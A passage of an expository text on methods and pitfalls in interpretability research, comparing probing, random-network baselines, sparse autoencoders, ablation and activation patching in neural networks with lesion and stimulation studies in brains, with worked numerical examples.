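Control tasks can also change which layer appears to represent a property best. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its probe selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

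*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected to the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. If it did, it should be the same whatever activations the probe receives, but it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the probe can read each word's identity from the activations. The objection is sound, though it also helps the paper's own method, which ranked last on probe selectivity. It matters more when comparing two layers, as in the ELMo example, than when comparing two probes on the same layer.

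*Description-length probing*, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, accounts for how hard the task was to learn as well as how accurate the probe became. It measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next batch. A label takes −log₂ p bits to send if the probe gives it probability p.

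Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take 1,000 bits to encode without the activations. If a probe learns the task from the first 100 labels and then gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, the total description length is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. If it learns nothing until it has seen 800 labels and then does equally well, the total is about 815 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the activations make the property easy to find only in the first case. A probe that memorises words one at a time has a long description length because each new word adds bits.

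Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives Hewitt and Liang's formula and describes a high score as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong because, although a high score makes memorisation by the probe unlikely, a probe for refusal could get one by detecting the topic of the prompt.

Some recent controls are closer to the permutation tests used in brain imaging than to a measure of how much a probe can memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small networks that had learned formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. As a control, it shuffled the sequences of labels among the inputs, using ten shuffles and three separately trained sets of models. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached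 at least 99.97%. This is good evidence that the procedure does not produce high accuracy when labels are unrelated to inputs. However, a shuffled label no longer goes with a particular word or input, so memorising the training cases would not help a control probe on new ones.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A probe can also succeed because the input carries information about the property, even if the model has learned nothing about it. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. This gives a *null baseline*, which is the result the method produces when the claimed function is absent.

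Méloux and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after the dead fish whose scan appeared to show brain activity. They replaced the weights of BERT, a transformer for analysing text, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied, and correlated the sentences' positions along each direction with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

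They deliberately left out any correction for multiple comparisons, and they call the result the easy case because a correction would remove it. The harder case is a probe whose accuracy is far above chance but no higher than on a random network. This can happen because a random network still turns the word "awful" into the same vector every time. Later layers scramble the vectors, but enough of each word's identity may survive for a probe to learn which words go with bad reviews. The information about sentiment then comes from the researcher's labels, and the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

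For these cases, Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the whole analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

Each of the three experiments compared the trained network with 20 random networks. The lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If one random network does as well, p rises to 0.095.

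The first experiment probed BERT for sentiment again, with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a large margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. The second experiment probed for parts of speech, with 500 sentences. Only the middle layers remained significant when compared with the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller in this comparison than against always guessing the most common tag.

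The third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors at the input. The word vectors alone predicted location far better than guessing. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly, but by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. A small difference can be that many standard deviations if the random networks hardly differ from each other, which is another reason to report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

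BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though the test found no significant advantage. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small advantage. Averaging over the sentence may also remove what the model adds, such as the effect of "not" on "good". The significant results for parts of speech would not remain significant after a strict Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which requires at least 239 random networks for any result to reach significance. Running that many takes little compute for a small model, and the formula works for any number of networks.

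Different random baselines test different claims. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything. Randomising everything except the word vectors, as in the experiment on places, tests whether the later layers added to what the vectors already contained. Méloux and colleagues also suggest using partly trained models, randomising one block of the network at a time, and randomly rotating a layer's activations. A rotation leaves all the information available to a linear probe but changes which units carry it, so it is a good test of whether a particular unit contains information about faces but no use for testing whether the layer does.

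They consider passing a comparison with random networks a low bar. They think the more serious problem, which this comparison does not address, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that the researcher has thought of and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that looks for features without labels. It assumes superposition, with each feature stored as a direction and only a few features active at a time. For a layer's activations x, it computes an approximation

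x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

Each d is a learned direction, and each z, called a *latent*, is how strongly that direction is present. An encoder computes the latents from x, and a decoder multiplies them by the directions and adds the results. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping most latents at zero. There are usually many times more latents than units. Researchers then read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". This is a localisation claim about a direction, and there may be tens of thousands of them in one layer.

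There are too many labels to check by hand, so researchers use a language model to write and score them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent. It was then given passages with some words marked, and had to pick out the markings that fitted the explanation.

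In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that "cat" never had the same vector twice. Scores in this control were close to chance, which suggests that the random networks had scored well because each word kept a consistent vector.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is already a sum of a few rare features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z contains the sparse latents. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the latents. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found that these steps seemed to make activations even sparser in experiments with artificial data, but they do not claim to know which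 effect explains their main result.

Although the scores were similar, the latents in the trained and random models differed in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity across words, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not increase with depth. An explanation such as "the word 'cat'" is accurate and easy to score, but it can be true of a network that has learned nothing.

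Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where a rare word often expresses a rare concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any one part of the input.

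In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random directions. The second had directions that training could adjust, but only while they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. The third had a mostly random encoder, in which training could adjust only how strong a match was needed to activate each latent.

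The SAEs whose directions stayed near their random start did almost as well as ordinary ones. Their automated explanations scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, where guessing would score 0.5. Predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from single latents gave 0.69 against 0.72. Changing one fact at a time, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, gave 0.73 against 0.72.

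This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction can learn a lot while staying near its random start. The layer in the study has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with the direction that training moves it towards. The completely fixed versions did worse on several measures. They reconstructed about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts.

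The SAEs with fixed directions still matched ordinary ones at predicting concepts in some settings, where both scored 0.70. But their encoders were trained. Because the encoder determines when a latent is active, the random encoder is the more relevant baseline for claims about what a latent responds to. It scored 0.65, and about 30% of its latents had explanations that scored above 0.7. The layer had 73,728 latents, so a search for the one that best matches a concept will probably find a match even if training never shaped what the latents respond to. A researcher who reports that one latent detects sentiment should also report how well the best latent of a random encoder does.

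Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the true directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type found 43% and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the network represents.

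Both papers criticise the scores, but neither claims that SAEs find nothing real. That seems right, since the measure of spread over words did distinguish trained networks from random ones. A high average interpretability score is weak evidence that a particular latent reflects something the network learned. Stronger evidence has to come from the latent itself, such as a response to the same idea in different words.

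### What a random network controls for

Comparing a trained network with a random one controls for everything the two share, including the information in the input, the architecture, the flexibility of the probe and the number of units or latents searched. If the probe does clearly better on the trained network, training made the property easier to read from the activations.

A probe may beat a random-network baseline because training taught the network something other than the property being probed. A language model learns to distinguish topics and a random network does not, so a probe for harmful requests could beat the baseline by detecting that a prompt is about weapons or drugs. Ruling this out requires comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics, just as studies of the face area had to compare responses to faces with responses to hands and houses.

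A random baseline also does little to show where a property is computed. Information that layer 3 writes to the residual stream may remain readable at layer 20, so a probe could beat the baseline in every layer from 3 to 20 even if layers 4 to 20 did nothing with the property. The layer where accuracy first rises above the baseline is a better candidate, but the rise may be gradual, or the property may have been present earlier in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

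A trained network's failure to beat a random one is also hard to interpret. Training can remove information that the task does not require, whereas a random network may preserve most of its input. A probe could therefore predict a word's spelling less accurately from a trained layer than from a random one, for example, because the trained layer represents the word's meaning instead.

### Information that the system uses

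Neither control tasks nor random networks can show that the system uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2021) tested language models trained on tasks that did not require a particular linguistic property, and probes could still detect the property. A model might retain it from earlier training, or because it comes with the words and the task does not penalise keeping it. Probes are therefore likely to be accurate for many properties that have no effect on the answer.

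Hu and colleagues take their human vision example from a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues, which found that only some of the areas carrying category information predicted people's categorisation. The study relies on a classifier separating some pictures more clearly than others. If people use the same information to decide whether a picture shows an animal, they should respond more slowly to pictures close to the classifier's boundary.

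Such a relation is stronger evidence of use than decoding accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation. An unclear picture may be harder to decode from an area and also take people longer to categorise, even if the area plays no part in the decision. The comparison gives more convincing evidence against a region than for it. If a region's activity separates animals from objects but is unrelated to how quickly or accurately people do so, the decoded pattern is unlikely to be the information they use, provided the measurements are reliable enough to detect a relation.

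In a language model, researchers can remove the information a probe detects and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until a linear probe could no longer find the property. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The original probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of the size of this effect.

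Removing any set of directions lowers performance somewhat, so the drop is only informative if it is larger than the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Suppose a model predicts 60% of missing words correctly, and this falls to 45% without the part-of-speech directions but only to 58% without random ones. The 13-point difference is evidence that the model was using something in the part-of-speech directions. If accuracy fell to 45% in both cases, there would be no evidence that part of speech mattered, even if the original probe had been 97% accurate.

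## Lesions and stimulation in brains

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses some information by removing it. Neurologists have long relied on a cruder version of this test, because strokes, injuries and operations destroy or remove parts of the brain. A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but the person might manage just as well without it. If people who lose the region can no longer do the task, that possibility is ruled out. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, consider necessity arguably the strongest test of what a region does, and only disrupting the region can establish necessity.

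The best-known lesion case is H.M., a patient who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses his case to explain the appeal of lesion evidence, but calls the approach only quasi-experimental, because researchers don't assign brain damage at random and a patient may have had unnoticed small strokes or cognitive problems before the injury.

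Damage also doesn't show which computational step a region performs. H.M.'s memory loss could mean that the hippocampus stored new memories or that it only helped other regions store them. Some damage has effects so general that it provides no evidence about the task being tested. For example, a patient who is constantly drowsy will do badly on almost any test.

### Single and double dissociations

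To rule out general effects, researchers give patients a second task. Suppose two patients and a group of healthy people take one test of recognising faces and another of recognising objects (the scores are invented):

| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 95% | 95% |
| Patient with damage to area A | 55% | 94% |
| Patient with damage to area B | 93% | 58% |

If damage to brain area A impairs a patient's ability to recognise faces but not objects, the patient shows a *single dissociation*. Drowsiness or poor eyesight would probably have lowered the patient's scores on both tasks. If a second patient has damage to area B that impairs only object recognition, the two patients together show a *double dissociation*.

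A single dissociation can arise because one task is harder. Suppose recognising objects and recognising faces draw on the same general resource, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. Objects take 40 units and faces take 80, and a person with fewer units than a task needs scores proportionally lower. Healthy people score 95% on both tests. A patient left with 50 units still scores 95% on objects, but only 95 × 50 ÷ 80, or 59%, on faces. The damage seems to have hit a face area, although no such area exists in this example. Checking that healthy people do equally well on both tests would not reveal the problem, since 100 units are enough for either.

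This explanation cannot account for the patient with damage to B, because anyone with too few units for objects also has too few for faces. Many neuropsychologists have therefore treated a double dissociation as proof that two tasks depend on separate modules. It is hard to see how damage to a single undivided system that performed both tasks could impair either one and spare the other.

A system can be unevenly organised without having separate modules. For example, a strip of cortex might have ten segments that all contribute to both face and object recognition. The contribution to faces falls steadily from 19% in the first segment to 1% in the last, and the contribution to objects rises from 1% to 19%. Losing the first three segments removes 51% of what supports face recognition and 9% of what supports object recognition. Losing the last three does the reverse. Two patients with these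 lesions could show a clear double dissociation, even though the strip has no internal border. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks do not depend equally on the same tissue, but weaker evidence that each task has its own module.

*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites earlier work on why both kinds of dissociation may be unreliable. One practical danger is selecting patients whose differences arose by chance. Suppose a clinic tests 500 patients whose damage affects face and object recognition equally, and looks for differences that chance produces 2.5% of the time in each direction. It will find about 12 patients who seem worse at faces and about 12 who seem worse at objects. Any patient from the first group, paired with any from the second, would appear to show a publishable double dissociation. Retesting the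 patients would expose most of these false dissociations.

### Strokes follow the blood vessels

Researchers usually pool data from many patients to find out which area a function needs. At each voxel, they test whether people with damage there are more likely to have a deficit in that function, much as an fMRI analysis tests each voxel for activity. This works if damage to one voxel is unrelated to damage to others. Strokes violate that assumption because a blocked artery kills the tissue it supplies, so the same voxels tend to die together.

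Suppose damage to any part of area A causes a deficit, and every stroke that reaches A also damages a neighbouring area B, which has no role in the deficit. Out of 100 patients, 10 have lost B and the front half of A, 10 have lost B and the back half of A, and 80 have lost neither area. All 20 patients with the deficit have damage to B, but only 10 of them have damage at any given voxel in A. A voxel-by-voxel map of the association between damage and deficit will therefore show a stronger association in B than in A. Scanning another 1,000 patients with the same pattern of damage would make this misleading result more statistically significant.

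Mah and colleagues measured how large this error is in practice, using scans of 581 stroke patients. Nobody knows the true location of most functions, so they simulated deficits with known locations. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labelled every patient whose lesion included it as having a deficit, ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the resulting cluster. The average error was 15.7 mm, about the width of a typical cortical region. The errors tended to run along the arteries, shifting the inferred locations from the cortex into the deep white matter or towards the middle cerebral artery.

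In the simplest simulations, a researcher could avoid the error by looking at the peak of the cluster, since no voxel can predict the deficit better than the voxel that defines the deficit. Looking at the peak helped much less in a more realistic version, where the deficit usually followed damage to at least 20% of a Brodmann area, one of the standard divisions of the cortex. The peak was on average 15.2 mm from the centre of the true area. Some of that distance is harmless, because a peak can lie inside a large area and still be far from its centre.

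Lesion mapping can attribute to one area a function that depends on two others. Researchers have disagreed about which damage causes visuospatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. Some evidence points to one area in the frontal lobe and another in the parietal lobe, while one study pointed to the superior temporal gyrus. When Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either the frontal or the parietal area, the standard method produced a map centred on the superior temporal gyrus. The study's result could therefore have come from damage elsewhere, though the simulation does not show that it did.

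To address this, they propose a classifier that considers all voxels at once. On the simulated neglect patients, it correctly identified 80% of those with the deficit and 97% of those without it, and its largest weights fell in the two true areas. However, they tested only two pairs of areas, and they expect real studies to need hundreds or thousands of patients. Replying to a commentary on the paper, Nachev (2014) stressed in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that the problem comes from the structure of lesions, not from functions being spread over networks. Even a researcher looking for a single critical area therefore needs a model that considers all voxels together. According to *Artificial intelligence and stroke imaging*, the best form for such a model is still debated.

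### Lesions that share connections

Patients with the same symptom sometimes have damage in different places. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia caused by lesions outside the hippocampus. Researchers use *lesion-network mapping* to look for connections that such lesions share. For each lesion site, they look up which regions normally rise and fall in activity with it, using an atlas based on scans of thousands of other people. Regions connected to nearly all the lesions become candidates for the network behind the symptom. Because the connections come from other people's brains, the map shows only which regions a lesion might have disturbed in a given patient.

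Critics have recently questioned whether these maps are specific to the symptom. Every study uses much the same atlas, and some regions have connections almost everywhere. Suppose a hub region has connections to 80% of the brain. About 16 of 20 lesions that cause amnesia will be connected to it by chance, and so will about 16 of 20 lesions that cause any other symptom. Averaging the connections of widely scattered lesions gives something close to each region's average connection with the whole brain, whatever the symptom.

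Defenders of the method rely on a control in which researchers also map lesions that cause other symptoms and keep only the connections that distinguish the two groups. This comparison is right for the same reason that reverse inference needs the rate of activity when the mental process is absent. But the test is hard to pass for a hub. Even if 19 of the 20 amnesia lesions had connections to it, a result at least that high would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The comparison lesions should also come from similar parts of the brain, or the analysis may pick up differences between arteries instead of symptoms.

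### Brief silencing and permanent damage

A lesion can mislead even if it destroys only one region, because other regions lose the signals it sent them. Neurologists call the temporary effects of damage on distant regions *diaschisis*. In animals, experimenters can instead silence a region for minutes with a drug or for fractions of a second with light. The results seem easier to interpret than those of a lesion, since the brain has little time to adapt.

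Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that briefly silencing a brain area can be more misleading than destroying it. They studied zebra finches, whose songs depend on a brain area called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from a second area, Nif. When the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, with nearly the same songs as before. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the songs broke down into variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds or of adults without HVC. From the drug experiment alone, they might have concluded that Nif produces part of the song.

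The same dose injected slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, which suggests that the drug had not acted by leaking into HVC. The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and recovered over the following hours. Their songs were reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had recovered by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif had larger initial changes in HVC activity.

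HVC can probably produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input. A computer model gave similar results when its neurons gradually became easier to trigger after the loss. Otchy and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other mechanisms of recovery. Four birds is a small sample, but the recordings are fairly direct evidence of the indirect effect.

They found the same conflict in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in five rats. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before. It had not practised in the meantime, so it had not relearned the task.

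Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish *instructive* regions, which supply information or computation that the behaviour needs, from *permissive* ones, whose activity allows other regions to work. Nif and the motor cortex seem to be permissive for performing these two skills, but they may still be instructive for something else. For example, rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task.

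Permanent lesions do not always settle the question. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that an animal may recover because the lost region was never directly involved, or because another region took over. The finches regained their own individual songs without practice, which favours the first explanation. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of silencing neurons with light, said the conflict did not surprise him, since any one manipulation may give only partial information.

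### When one part can stand in for another

Compensation causes the opposite error by making a region that contributes appear unnecessary. *Methods matter* describes two structures in the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing either one causes only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes a lasting deficit. Someone who tested the structures one at a time would conclude that neither was needed.

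The two halves of the brain can also compensate for each other. In *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions*, finches that lost a thalamic area called Uva on one side recovered most of their song within 15 days, though the order of the syllables remained slightly different. Finches that lost it on both sides still sang badly after 35 days. The recovery after one-sided damage suggests that the intact side compensated.

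*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) examined this on a much shorter timescale, in the mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues use to illustrate their fourth principle. During the short delay before a movement, the mouse's premotor cortex could plausibly maintain its plan in any of three ways. Each side might do so alone, the two sides might hold separate copies, or each might depend on the other.

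The plan returned after the researchers silenced one side. The silenced neurons could hardly have kept it, so something else must have restored it. That could have been the other side or a third region supplying both. But a third region should also have restored the plan after the researchers silenced both sides, and the plan did not return. An experimenter who silenced only one side and then checked the mouse's plan at the end of the delay might have found nothing wrong.

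Testing for redundancy quickly becomes impractical. If the cortex has 400 regions, there are 400 single lesions to try but 79,800 pairs. Normal behaviour after a single lesion is therefore weak evidence that the region plays no part, unless the researcher has a good idea which other region might replace it.

### Stimulating the fusiform face area

People who need surgery for epilepsy sometimes have electrodes placed on the brain to locate the source of their seizures. With their consent, researchers can pass a small current through an electrode and ask them what changes. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) did this with one patient, a 45-year-old man. They stimulated two sites a centimetre apart in the right fusiform gyrus, which fMRI and recordings from the electrodes had shown to be selective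 for faces.

| Stimulation | What he was looking at | Trials | What he reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-selective electrodes | A person in the room | 7 | The face became distorted |
| Sham, with no current | A person in the room | 4 | No change |
| Nearby electrodes | A person in the room | 3 | No change to the face |
| Face-selective electrodes | A television or a balloon with writing | 2 | Slight changes he could not fully describe |

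The patient told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." He reported distortion in seven of the 14 trials with faces. If those reports had fallen at random, the chance of all seven coinciding with current through the face-selective electrodes would be 1 in 3,432, so luck is a poor explanation. The evidence that the effect was specific to faces is weaker, because it rests on only two trials with objects and he noticed something in both. A result from one person is also compatible, at the 5% level, with a population in which only 5% of people would experience the distortion.

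The distortion did not clearly impair recognition. He misnamed one of five photographs of famous people during stimulation and two of five during sham trials, but five photographs are too few to detect anything but a drastic effect. Studies of brain damage provide better evidence about recognition, since damage to the fusiform gyrus can leave people unable to perceive or name faces properly. However, natural lesions are rarely confined to the face area.

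Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, stimulated 52 fusiform sites in a new group of patients. Stimulation distorted the patients' perception of faces at 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3 of the 28 others. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance would produce one at least as large about 16% of the time, even if the sites were independent. The three effective sites that were not face-selective were next to sites that were, and the researchers think the current probably spread. Position seemed to matter more than selectivity, as all nine effective sites were in the posterior part of the fusiform gyrus. A region's selectivity was therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of stimulating it. The researchers call the patients' reports anecdotal because clinical constraints prevented a properly controlled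 experiment.

The current may also act far from the electrode. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, researchers stimulated four face-selective regions in one patient while recording from others. Face selectivity fell in distant regions, including some in the opposite hemisphere. A patient might therefore see a distorted face because of a disturbance away from the electrode. Parvizi and colleagues suggest using methods that affect only local neurons, such as cooling the tissue. That would avoid the spread of current along nerve fibres, but the finch results show that silencing even a small area can disrupt the areas that depend on its signals.

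## Ablation and patching in neural networks

Ablating part of a neural network avoids several difficulties of brain lesions. Researchers can remove exactly one component, run the model on the same prompt with and without it, and then put it back. The weights don't change during the experiment, so the network cannot recover over several days as the finches did. However, removing a component immediately changes the input to later layers, and their response can hide or exaggerate the component's contribution.

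### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero (*zero ablation*), its average output over many prompts (*mean ablation*) or its output on another prompt, usually chosen at random (*resample ablation*).

Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 4.1 on harmful prompts and 3.9 on harmless ones. Zero ablation on a harmful prompt changes it by 4.1, although only 0.2 of that is related to harmfulness. If later layers need the coordinate to be near 4 to work properly, the model may start writing nonsense, and a researcher who only counts refusals could mistake this for evidence that the head controls refusal. Mean ablation would set the coordinate to about 4.0, and resampling from harmless prompts would set it to 3.9, so both keep the part that is the same for harmful and harmless prompts.

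The average can also be an unnatural value. A coordinate that is always −1 or 1 may average 0, a value it never takes. Resampling uses a value that the head does produce, but the result then depends on which prompt the value came from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them. The choice of prompts also determines what the ablation removes. Replacing a head's output on one harmful prompt with its output on another removes information about the particular request, but not the information that the request was harmful.

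No ablation method is always the least disruptive. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting units in image-recognition networks to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because units in those networks cannot be negative and are often exactly zero. In language models, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that zero ablation disturbed the overall size of the residual stream the most. If a component seems important under only one kind of ablation, the effect may come from the replacement value.

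### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second prompt, which the researcher chooses to differ from the first in one respect. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher then measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
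2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers run as usual and record the new score.

The researcher then calculates

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If the score is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 1.0 after patching, the effect is (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ (3.0 + 1.0), or 0.5. The patch restored half of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores. A value of 0 means the patch left the corrupted score unchanged and 1 means it fully restored the clean score, but values below 0 and above 1 are possible. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. If the clean and corrupted scores are 0.2 and 0.1, a change of only 0.1 counts as complete restoration, so the raw scores are worth reporting too.

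The two prompts work like the conditions in cognitive subtraction. The answer to both is a city, so a head that encodes this will have a similar activation in both, and patching it will have little effect even if the model needs the head to answer. If patching a head has a large effect, the head may encode the name of the city, the name of the landmark, or something else that differs between the prompts, such as the country.

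Patching can also go in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was *necessary*. With two heads, the tests can give opposite results:

| Patch | Either head is enough | The model needs both heads |
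|---|---|---|
| One clean activation into the corrupted run | Full effect | No effect |
| One corrupted activation into the clean run | No effect | Full effect |
| Both heads, in either direction | Full effect | Full effect |

Both terms apply only to these prompts and this network. A "sufficient" head still depends on the later layers that turn its output into a word.

Patching everything takes a long time. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 20,480 patches for a single 20-token prompt. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation:

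estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

If an activation rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the gradient of the score in the corrupted run is 3, the estimated effect on the score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. For a vector, the researcher multiplies the change in each coordinate by its gradient and adds the results.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose an activation a contributes nothing to the score until it exceeds 1, and a − 1 after that. If it is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, the gradient at 0 is zero and so is the estimate, but the real effect is 2. Researchers usually then run the actual patching experiment on the highest-ranked components. This removes false positives but does not find components that the estimate missed, so it makes sense to patch a random sample of low-ranked ones as well.

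### Redundant components

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and either of two attention heads is enough to produce a refusal. Removing either head alone leaves the count at 90, but removing both might lower it to 5. Someone who ablated the heads only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to refusal. The same mistake is possible with the two eye-movement structures in the primate brain.

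*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and treats it as one reason incompatible explanations can fit the same network. The problem can also affect single units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports units that were individually redundant even though the model used the features they tracked.

As with brain regions, testing every combination is impractical, since the 1,024-head model has 523,776 pairs of heads. *Shapley values*, from game theory, summarise what a component contributes across many combinations. The researcher starts with all the components ablated, restores them one by one in some order, and records how much each adds. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

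If either of two heads is enough, whichever returns first adds the full effect and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of ½. But if the model needs both heads, whichever returns second adds the full effect, and each again gets ½. A Shapley value can therefore reveal a contribution that single ablations miss, but it doesn't show whether the heads are redundant. An interaction term does:

interaction = effect of both − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

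This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the redundant heads and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the heads that only work together.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, calculated Shapley values for the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Each layer has eight *experts*, which are alternative perceptrons, and the model sends each token to only some of them. One expert in an early layer contributed heavily to all three tasks, and removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

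They then removed experts in order of their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on school maths problems, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

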